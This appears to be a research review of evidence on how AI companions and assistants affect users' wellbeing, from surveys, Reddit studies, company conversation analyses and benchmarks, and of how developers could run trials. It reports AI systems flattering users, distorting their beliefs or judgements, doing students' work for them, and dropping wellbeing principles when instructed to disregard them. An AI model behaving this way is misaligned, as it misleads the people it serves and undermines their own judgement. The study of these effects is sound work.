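$$0.37 \times (-0.08) + 0.63 \times 0.05 \approx 0$$

A return rate of 37% is too low to support an estimate of −0.03 SD for Character.AI users in general. There is no particular reason to think that chatbots helped the people who didn't return, but the researchers can't rule out an effect that small. The low return rate matters less for the finding that intense users tended to remain intense, because that link was many times larger. Even if everyone had returned, the researchers couldn't tell whether low wellbeing came before or after the heavy use reported in the same survey.

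### What a single survey can find

Surveys that question people only once can't show whether chatbot use or poor wellbeing came first, but they can show which users are doing badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and others, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covered 1,131 Character.AI users, some of whom probably also took part in the year-long study. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but slightly over half described them with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A company that asked users only why they use its chatbots would miss most of those who treat them as companions.

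Intense chatbot use at first seemed to go with higher wellbeing. But when the researchers separated users by type, intense users with small social networks had lower wellbeing, especially if they used chatbots for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive personal matters with chatbots also tended to have lower wellbeing, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing.

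Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, told Stanford HAI that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't show that chatbots cause this, since people with few friends and a lot on their minds would have lower wellbeing and more to confide even if chatbots had no effect on them. It does support the weaker claim that a user with few friends who confides in a chatbot every night is more likely than most to be struggling. A company could use that to decide whom to offer help, but not to conclude that limiting their use would make them better off.

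For *Chatbot Companionship* (2025, first version 2024), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more, most often Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. People with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but the correlation was only 0.10, so session length accounts for about 1% of the differences in loneliness. The correlation was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for personality, the size of people's social networks and problematic use. How often people used a chatbot had no significant link with loneliness.

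The traits that did correlate with loneliness were mostly ones that people probably had before they used a chatbot. The strongest was neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distressed, followed by having a small social network. Together with a few other factors, these accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. We would expect this if self-selection produced most of the correlation between chatbot use and loneliness. But heavy chatbot use could also shrink a person's social network, and then adjusting for network size would hide some of the harm.

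Liu and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort people into seven profiles. The two profiles with the highest scores for problematic use differed greatly in loneliness. "Fulfilled dependent users" (18% of the sample) had the longest sessions and were less lonely than average, while "lonely moderate users" (14%) were lonely and socialized little. If the two groups are real, a warning triggered by heavy use would reach many people who are doing well.

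However, the profiles overlap a great deal. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close people are to their own profile and to the nearest other one. The average here was −0.04, so people were on average no closer to their own profile than to the nearest other one. The researchers call the profiles exploratory, and another team with a different sample could easily find different ones.

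### Replika users on Reddit

Survey answers depend on what people remember and choose to report. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by studying what people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a forum about Replika. The study selected people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" between January 2023 and February 2025, and its final comparison included 1,984 of them.

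The researchers compared these people with three other groups of Reddit users: those who posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, those who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and those who posted about none of these. They used propensity score matching to make the groups more alike. A statistical model estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user from how often they posted, which words they used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. The researchers then sorted people into narrow bands by this probability and compared Replika users only with others in the same band.

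Matching can't deal with differences that the researchers didn't measure, so they also subtracted each group's starting level, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{Replika}_{\text{after}} - \text{Replika}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

If lonely-sounding posts rose from 2% to 4% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% among the others, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The table gives the researchers' estimates, which appear to be in percentage points of a person's posts in the first three rows.

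| Change in language | Against users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Against users of voice assistants | Against users of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Focus on other people | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |
| Pleasantness of words about grief | +6.68 | +7.58 | −2.54 (not significant) |

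The last two rows contain the comforting signs. Replika users wrote more about relationships, and their language about grief became more pleasant than that of two of the three comparison groups. The researchers take this to mean that a companion may help people express difficult emotions. The distressing signs were more consistent, appearing against all three groups. The researchers report that language about loneliness was 63% to 106% higher among Replika users than among the matched groups, but lonely-sounding posts are rare, so by the table's figures the increase is about one extra post in every 170 to 230.

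A change that small could come from people writing about different subjects. The researchers collected each person's whole Reddit history, so the second year would include posts in the Replika forums. Someone who joins such a forum may explain why they wanted company, which would make their posts sound lonelier even if they feel no worse. The rise in language about other people could have a similar cause, since a post about what "she" said may be about a Replika.

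The software that detected lonely posts adds to this problem. It was right about 90% of the time in tests. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 posts are lonely and that the software is right 90% of the time on both lonely posts and others. It will flag 18 of the lonely posts and 98 of the others, so about five in six flagged posts will be mistakes. If a change of subject raised the error rate from 10% to 10.5%, the apparent increase in loneliness would be nearly as large as the one in the table.

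The start dates are uncertain too, because the researchers counted from a person's first post in a Replika forum, and some people had probably used the app for months by then. Others may have come to the forum because something had gone wrong. In early 2023, for example, Replika's maker abruptly removed the app's erotic roleplay feature, which distressed many users. Difference-in-differences can't remove a shock that affects only one of the groups, so some of the distress in the table may reflect losing a companion rather than having one.

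*AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news release from the Helsinki computing institute HIIT, presents the research as one of the first causal studies of its kind, but the researchers say it gives no definitive answer on whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad. Drawing on interviews with 18 users of companion apps, they explain the mixed results by saying that a companion who is always available makes human relationships seem like more effort. One young woman said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends because Replika was enough. Her account is close to the explanation that Ibrahim and colleagues gave for their three-week trial, but it comes from one person, and she may already have been withdrawing from her friends.

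Others described the opposite. One man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out practised with a chatbot character that resembled her, and found that it helped him order his thoughts. An experiment Dunn describes to the Association for Psychological Science supports his account. Her team asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half then prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The experiment is stronger evidence than an interview, but preparing for one conversation is a much narrower use of AI than keeping a companion for a year.

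## What conversation records show

Companies that run AI assistants have records of the conversations themselves, while outside researchers mostly have to rely on surveys and public posts. OpenAI and Anthropic have published analyses of millions of conversations, including some with the very heavy users and people in crisis whom trials tend to miss. These analyses are good evidence of what people talk to assistants about and how the assistants respond, but much weaker evidence about wellbeing, because they contain almost no outcome measures and cover only people who use the product.

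### Studying conversations without reading them

Researchers write a question, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support, and have a language model answer it for each transcript. They do this because employees can't read millions of private conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. A program that sorts things into categories like this is called a classifier, and the researchers see only its labels and the totals.

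Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes, such as whether it suggests loneliness or dependence. The other 20 check for specific details, such as whether the user seems distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, or whether the assistant calls the user "honey". The researchers ran a detailed classifier only on conversations that a related broad one had flagged. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but it means the detailed classifiers can't find anything in conversations the broad ones miss.

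Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations by subject. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. An algorithm then clusters similar summaries, and a model describes each cluster. This lets researchers learn, without reading any of the conversations, that people are asking for help with breakup messages.

A classifier is useful only if people would mostly agree with its labels. To check Claude's labels in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic had three people label conversations that users had agreed to share. They practised on 11 conversations and settled their disagreements, then labelled 100 more independently, according to the study's appendix. Claude's labels matched theirs 94% of the time on whether the user mainly wanted something written, 90% on whether Claude had pushed back, and 84% on the type of emotional conversation.

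Agreement with human labels can be high even when a classifier is useless for a rare category. If three conversations in 100 are emotional, a classifier that labels all of them unemotional will match the human labels 97% of the time but miss every emotional conversation. Researchers therefore also need to measure precision, the share of flagged conversations that belong in the category, and recall, the share of conversations in the category that the classifier flags.

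Phang and colleagues checked their classifiers against a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as describing overall patterns, not individual conversations. As a second check, they used ChatGPT's internal account identifiers to link the labels on a person's conversations to that person's answers in a short survey, without storing the conversations.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

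OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before this project, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to attract more emotional use than typing. From late 2024, they followed heavy users and a control group for about three months. The heavy users had been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of voice users.

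Published accounts differ on how many ChatGPT conversations Phang and colleagues analysed. The full text of their paper gives over 3 million, while the abstract they posted on the MIT Media Lab's website gives over 4 million. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) mentions nearly 40 million interactions, which probably refers to the roughly 36 million classifications the researchers ran, about a dozen per conversation.

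The vast majority of conversations had no emotional content. The classifiers flagged heavy users' conversations more often than the control group's, in some cases more than twice as often, but heavy users differed greatly from one another. Phang and colleagues looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users whose conversations were mostly in English. Most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of conversations for most of these users. Only the top tenth, about 600 people, had conversations flagged regularly, and a few people had more than half of theirs flagged.

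The researchers ranked people separately for each classifier, so the 600 who most often sought support may not be the same 600 who were most affectionate towards ChatGPT. The classifiers covered only voice conversations, so the study can't show how concentrated emotional use is among people who type for hours.

In mid-November 2024, 4,076 people answered the survey, of whom 1,743 were heavy users. Heavy users and the other respondents gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. Among the about 400 respondents whose conversations were mostly in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But respondents chose to fill in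 a pop-up that appeared only on the website. The survey therefore missed people who used only the phone app, which was at first the only way to use voice mode.

Over the study, the share of conversations with emotional content mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small minority of heavy users. The fall may be partly due to how the study selected heavy users. People entered that group on one of their busiest days, which for some may have come during a bad week. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have biased what they observed.

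### Support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic analysed about 4.5 million Claude conversations from two weeks in April 2025 and classified 2.9% of them as emotional or personal. These included counselling, coaching, relationship advice, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all the conversations. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay, so records from a companion app would probably look very different.

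These are shares of conversations, not people, so they can be consistent with the survey by Kirk and colleagues, in which a third of British adults had used AI for company or support in the past year. If a woman has 30 conversations with Claude in a month and one is about her divorce, she uses AI for support, but only about 3% of her conversations are emotional. Anthropic didn't analyse individual users, so it couldn't count people like her. Its sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any emotional category, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the totals but also made those users impossible to study.

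Anthropic also compared the tone of users' first three messages with their last three, in conversations with at least six user messages. Tone, scored from −1 to +1, became slightly more positive on average, though the most common result was no change. Anthropic was reassured to find no clear downward spirals. But people usually describe a problem at the start and discuss it more neutrally later, as the company acknowledges, so the score could rise even if nobody felt better. The comparison also leaves out anyone who gave up in frustration before sending six messages.

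For its newer study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that around 6% of these sought advice about the user's own life, most often about health, careers, relationships or money. This figure counts requests for advice, which needn't be emotional (whether to accept a job offer, for example), so the rise from 2.9% to 6% doesn't mean that emotional use doubled in a year.

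A classifier also judged whether Claude had been sycophantic in these conversations. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When people asked about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Conversation records suit this kind of comparison because they contain everything the assistant said, but they can't show whether people who took the newer model's advice got on better with their partners.

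### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, describes people as disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate or when their judgements and actions don't reflect their own values. For example, a man might become convinced that his colleagues are spying on him because Claude agreed. He might let Claude decide whether his wife is a bad person, or send her a message Claude wrote that doesn't say what he means. The researchers could seldom tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly rated a conversation's potential to cause such harm, on four levels from none to severe.

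Researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. The user appeared severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

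These ratings are approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but that margin would include a moderate case rated as severe. The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure.

Some conversations contained signs that the potential harm had occurred. In about 700 conversations, 0.048% of the sample, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, people had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say it didn't sound like them. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

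The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of harm. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

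The researchers compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings before and after acting, so the results don't show that people were pleased at first and sorry later. They also identified many of the harmful actions and judgements by the user's expressions of regret. This partly explains the low ratings, since someone who has just written that they should have trusted their own intuition is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative. People who don't know that a belief is false have no reason to complain, so a company can learn from ratings only about the harms that users notice.

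The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share rose within the riskier subjects as well as overall, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. But the people who rate conversations may have changed too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model makes no such errors, 600 rated conversations remain, and the risky share rises from 2% to 3.3% even though the number of risky conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and don't attribute the trend to any model.

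### One user in a thousand

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis or emotional reliance in a given week. The figures date from October 2025, when GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The table multiplies the shares by that number to estimate how many people they represent.

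| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would overcount them.

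A small share of a very large number is still a large number. Suppose ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users while the share who seemed attached to it fell to 0.1%. The number of people would not change:

$$0.15\% \times 800 \text{ million} = 0.1\% \times 1.2 \text{ billion} = 1.2 \text{ million}$$

A newspaper could truthfully report that 1.2 million people seemed attached to ChatGPT even though, as OpenAI could point out, the rate had fallen by a third.

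A weekly share can also differ from the share of people affected over a longer period. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs every week, the yearly share would be 0.15% too. If different users showed signs each week, it could be as high as 52 times that, or 7.8%. The true figure is somewhere in between, but OpenAI's post doesn't give enough information to narrow it down.

The numbers are large enough to justify careful handling of these conversations, whatever caused the distress. But they don't measure ChatGPT's effect, because any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis. In the personal advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had only talked about hobbies were about as likely to have got worse by the follow-up as those who had discussed a problem. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know what share of similar people would show signs of crisis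 without it. ChatGPT would be adding 400,000 cases a week if that share were 0.10%, and preventing 400,000 if it were 0.20%.

Comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because people choose whether and how to use AI assistants. Phang and colleagues found an example of this self-selection. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers for signs of emotion flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones. But when the four-week trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the voice users did not clearly show more emotion. In the preliminary sample, people who wanted an emotional conversation had apparently chosen voice.

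A change in these shares from one year to the next also wouldn't show that ChatGPT was getting better or worse for people. If a larger share of users mentioned suicide next year, more of them might be suicidal, or more might trust ChatGPT enough to tell it. A falling share might mean that people had stopped confiding in it because its answers had become stiff. OpenAI could also have changed its definitions, and it warns that future measurements may not be comparable with these.

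### Mistakes on rare cases

Like the software that searched Reddit posts for loneliness, OpenAI's classifiers may raise more false alarms than they find real cases. Let $\pi$ be the true share of users with a rare condition, $s$ the share of them that the classifier finds, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{reported share} = \pi s + (1 - \pi) f$$

Suppose that 500 of every million users are planning suicide, and that the classifier finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the others, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. The reported share is then 0.14%, nearly three times the true 0.05%. The reported share could also be too low. If the classifier raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the reported share would be 0.15% when the true share was 0.30%.

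OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. That is sensible for a company trying to direct people to help, because missing a crisis can be fatal and an unneeded mention of a crisis line does little harm, but it is less suitable for counting people. OpenAI's post gives neither the precision nor the recall of its classifiers, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

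Conversation length can also distort the results. Phang and colleagues counted a conversation from their trial as emotional if any one message triggered a classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a 10-message conversation has about a 10% chance of a false flag and a 100-message conversation has a 63% chance. People who talk for longer would then look more emotional even if they were not. When the researchers corrected for this, the heaviest users in the trial scored relatively lower, though the overall pattern remained. For the platform's own records, they had the classifier judge each conversation as a whole.

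### What the records leave out

Transcripts record little of a user's life outside the conversation. If a woman stops phoning her sister because ChatGPT now answers her questions about the children's fevers, her transcripts will contain only the questions about fevers. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI assistants made people slightly less lonely, although few of their conversations had been personal. This suggests that the missing information matters. The effect may have come from the other conversations, most of which a classifier for emotional content would not have flagged.

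Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't see habits develop over months. Even a record of everything someone wrote to Claude would leave out what they told ChatGPT or a friend. Among conversations that suggested moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter came from people who seemed to have no working support from others. But the classifier inferred this from what people chose to mention, and some may have had friends they didn't bring up.

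The companies also control the data. OpenAI and Sharma's team have both published their classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can apply them to conversations that people donate. But they can't rerun the analysis on the original records, test another definition of emotional reliance on them, or find out what the companies measured and didn't publish. The companies do publish some results that are unflattering to their products, such as Anthropic's finding about ratings.

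Outside checks matter most when a company evaluates its own improvements. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of the company's mental health guidelines by 65 to 80%. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and measured the results. It also had clinicians rate responses, and they found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and they rated the responses without knowing what happened to the people who received them.

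## How a developer could test a claim about wellbeing

A developer who says that an assistant serves its users' long-term wellbeing is making one claim about how the assistant behaves and another about people's lives. The developer can check in a few days whether the assistant encourages a lonely user to call a friend, but needs a trial with a comparison group to find out whether lonely users do call their friends and are better off months later.

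### Checks before release

Developers and outside researchers often test an assistant's behaviour with simulated users. One language model plays a person with a problem, the assistant replies, and another model marks the conversation against a rubric of written criteria. This is cheap, and no real person gets bad advice.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) collects 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. Of these, 460 describe something an assistant should do, such as encouraging healthy relationships with other people, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as encouraging excessive use. A model wrote three scenarios for each criterion, each with a teenage and an adult version. For example, a learner who can't choose between a design course and a programming course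 might press the assistant to decide, and the assistant passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users in conversations of up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations.

The researchers tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of the others. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. In those conversations, they often did a student's work instead of helping the student do it.

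This doesn't mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations go badly, because the simulated users were told to persist and to change tactics if the assistant deflected them. Experts who read 86 of the conversations judged that 71% of them put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. Some criteria may also be faulty. All the models failed every test of whether they intruded on people's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the rubric before blaming the models.

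The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Suppose the experts are always right, and the judge is wrong about one in six good conversations and one in six bad ones. A model that truly passes 60% of the time will score 56.7%, and one that truly passes 63% will score 58.7%. The three-point gap shrinks to two, which makes it harder to tell similar models apart.

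HumaneBench also tests how easily someone can turn an assistant against its users. According to *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025), a company called Building Humane Technology gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It scored their answers against eight principles, including respect for users' attention and priority for long-term wellbeing. It ran the scenarios with no special instructions, with instructions to follow the principles, and with instructions to disregard them. All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default, but only four (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1) still did so when told to disregard the principles.

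The researchers meant these instructions to simulate how a user's words or behaviour might steer a model. But a lonely person doesn't usually tell a chatbot to ignore her wellbeing, while the maker of a companion app might in effect do so by telling the model to keep people talking for as long as possible. So the result is better evidence of what companies could do with these models than of what happens when someone confides in ChatGPT.

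### The tests in system cards

AI companies publish a system card with each major model to describe the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's 2026 cards cover user wellbeing only in a narrow sense. In a card from early in the year, Anthropic used the heading "user wellbeing" for tests on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders. In the later card for Claude Opus 4.8, it listed suicide, self-harm and disordered eating under mental health and gave child safety its own section. Bad replies can do the most damage in these conversations, so testing them first is sensible. But the tests would not detect a model that was slowly leading its users to see less of their friends.

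The cards do show when a new model gets worse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in some of their responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the models get in Anthropic's own app. Other companies that build apps on the same models write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit from the fix. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing.

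OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes tests on mental health and self-harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that these tests score only whether the model broke OpenAI's policy, when he cares most about whether the response helps or harms the user. A better rubric could come closer to measuring that. mpathic's new benchmark, which Fortune (2026) describes, scores whether a model detects risk, responds appropriately and avoids reinforcing harmful beliefs. But the users in such tests are fictional, so a developer can't check how they are doing a month later.

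Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their own scores "behavioral proxies". An assistant that passes a test of support for people's independence may not make them more independent. A benchmark score is a surrogate, so it needs the same kind of validation as a thumbs-up rating.

Existing trials suggest that the link between a model's rubric scores and its users' wellbeing varies. The warm and cold versions of Llama would score differently on many rubrics, but people's emotional health was the same whichever version they used. People who used the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, however, differed slightly from those who used the neutral version in how satisfied they were with their social lives. A developer could not have predicted from rubric scores alone which of these differences would matter to people.

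### A trial in a live product

Suppose a developer believes that a new, less agreeable version of its assistant, B, is better for people than the existing version, A. It could test that belief in the product itself.

The developer would first invite a random sample of users to take part and survey those who agree about their lives. It would then randomly assign them to A or B. It should assign accounts rather than conversations, so that each person gets the same version on every device for the whole trial. Six months would be long enough for habits to form, and much longer than the trials described in earlier sections.

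The surveys should come by email from a separate site, at the start and after one, three and six months. If the assistant asked the questions itself, people's answers might reflect how the conversation was going, and people who had stopped using the assistant would never see them. Losing their answers would undo the benefit of random assignment. Participants in both groups should get the same payment for answering, whether or not they still use the product.

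Before the trial starts, the developer should publish a plan that names one primary outcome, such as the score on the eight-item UCLA loneliness scale after six months. The developer can also measure contact with friends and relatives, mood, emotional dependence and hours of use, but a good result on one of those should not offset a bad result on loneliness.

The plan should also set a harm margin, the largest worsening that would count as too small to matter. A reasonable margin for loneliness might be 0.05 SD, half the difference that Zhao and colleagues found after two weeks without AI assistants. If scores vary as much as in the ChatGPT trial, this margin equals 0.3 of a point on the total score for the eight UCLA questions, the equivalent of three people in ten moving one answer by one step. The developer shouldn't choose the margin alone, because a generous margin makes almost any product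 look safe.

Finally, the plan should say how the developer will identify vulnerable users and what result for them would stop a launch. Vulnerable users could be people who start out very lonely, have few friends or have had depression. The developer has to classify them by their answers before the trial, not by how much they use the assistant during it, because the version being tested can change how much people use it. An independent board could review their results halfway through and have the power to end the trial early.

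After the trial, a developer that releases B should keep a small random group on the earlier version for another year or so. Engineers call this a holdback. It can reveal effects that take more than six months to appear, as well as gradual decline across releases. With a large enough sample, a version that truly makes people 0.03 SD lonelier would pass a test with a margin of 0.05. Five such releases in a year would make people 0.15 SD lonelier, even though each passed against the one before. Comparing each new version with the holdback would reveal the total.

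To claim that people are better off with the assistant than without it, the developer would also need a group that has no assistant, for example in a deactivation trial.

### How Google measured habits

Online companies have run long experiments for commercial reasons. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, by Microsoft researchers, gives the example of a price rise, which probably increases revenue at first and reduces it later as customers leave. Google had a similar problem with search ads, because people learn to ignore ads after seeing many poor ones and to look at them after seeing good ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015).

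Google's engineers measured this kind of learning by showing both groups the same page at the end of an experiment. Suppose one group sees four ads on a page and another sees two for three months. Their clicks will differ partly because the pages differ and partly because the people have changed, and running the experiment for longer won't separate the two causes. Then everyone sees three ads. If people from the four-ad group now click on 3.0% of pages and people from the two-ad group on 3.3%, the 0.3-point gap must come from what they have learned, within the limits of chance.

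This gives an answer only at the end, and habits may start to fade once the pages are the same. The engineers therefore also used a third group, which they drew afresh each day from a large pool of users. Each day, the new group and the long-term group both see four ads, but only the long-term group has had weeks to get used to them. Tracking the gap between their clicks from day to day shows how learning builds up. With data from many such studies, the engineers could predict the learned effect of a new change from measures in a short test. This addressed the problem that the conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) set out, of how to find the long-term effect on users while still being able to make decisions.

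A developer could borrow the last step of this design by having everyone use the same version for two weeks after six months on A or B. If people from group A still asked for reassurance more often, they would have learned to do so from A. Surveys could show whether a difference in loneliness also lasted. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they surveyed participants again two weeks after the participants got their assistants back.

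Google's advertising experiments are a better precedent for how to run a wellbeing trial than for why a company would act on the results. *Focus on the Long-term* (Linden, 2022) reports that Google cut advertising on mobile devices by half after finding that showing fewer ads made more money in the long run. That change suited both users and shareholders. But a wellbeing trial could find that the version people pay for most readily leaves them slightly lonelier, and the developer would lose money by acting on that result. Google could also record every user's clicks at no cost, whereas a developer has to persuade people to report how lonely they are.

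### How many people it takes

Measured in SDs, the difference between the averages of two groups of $n$ people has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is how much it typically varies by chance. To be statistically significant, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a trial to reach that point 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference $d$ has to be larger still, at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting $d = 2.80\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

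$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.3 SD takes about 175 people per group, and detecting 0.1 SD takes about 1,570, because a difference one-third as large needs nine times as many people.

Asking about loneliness at the start makes the trial much cheaper. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of $\rho$, adjusting for the first score removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the last one, and the number of people falls in proportion:

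$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}(1 - \rho^2)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the trial needs about 565 people per group instead of 1,570. A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for loneliness over a month. People's lives change more over six months, and if the correlation fell to 0.6, the trial would need about 1,005 per group.

To show that B does no harm, the developer should calculate the 95% interval for how much lonelier B makes people than A, and conclude that B is acceptable only if the whole interval lies below the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small trial would produce that result for almost any two versions. Showing that B does no harm requires more people than showing that it helps.

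If B is in truth exactly as good as A, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing follows from the same formula, with the margin in place of the difference:

$$n = \frac{15.7}{0.05^2} = 6{,}280$$

Adjusting for first scores with a correlation of 0.8 reduces this to about 2,260 per group. The standard error is then $\sqrt{2 \times 0.36 / 2{,}260}$, or about 0.018 SD, and the interval extends 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate. If the trial finds that B's users are 0.01 SD lonelier, the interval runs from −0.025 to 0.045, so B passes. If the estimate is 0.02, the interval runs from −0.015 to 0.055. The difference isn't significant, but B fails because the trial hasn't ruled out a harm larger than the margin.

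| What the trial should establish | People finishing per group | With first scores correlated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.3 SD | 175 | 63 |
| A difference of 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| That B is no more than 0.05 SD worse | 6,280 | 2,260 |

If a fifth of the participants drop out, as they did in the deactivation trial, the developer has to enrol about 2,825 people per group to end with 2,260. That is a lot for a university. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 for their study, and at that rate they would have to screen about 71,000 to find the 5,650 needed for both groups. But that is a very small sample for a company with hundreds of millions of users. At the $22.25 Zhao's team paid for a full set of surveys, surveying all 5,650 participants would cost only about $126,000.

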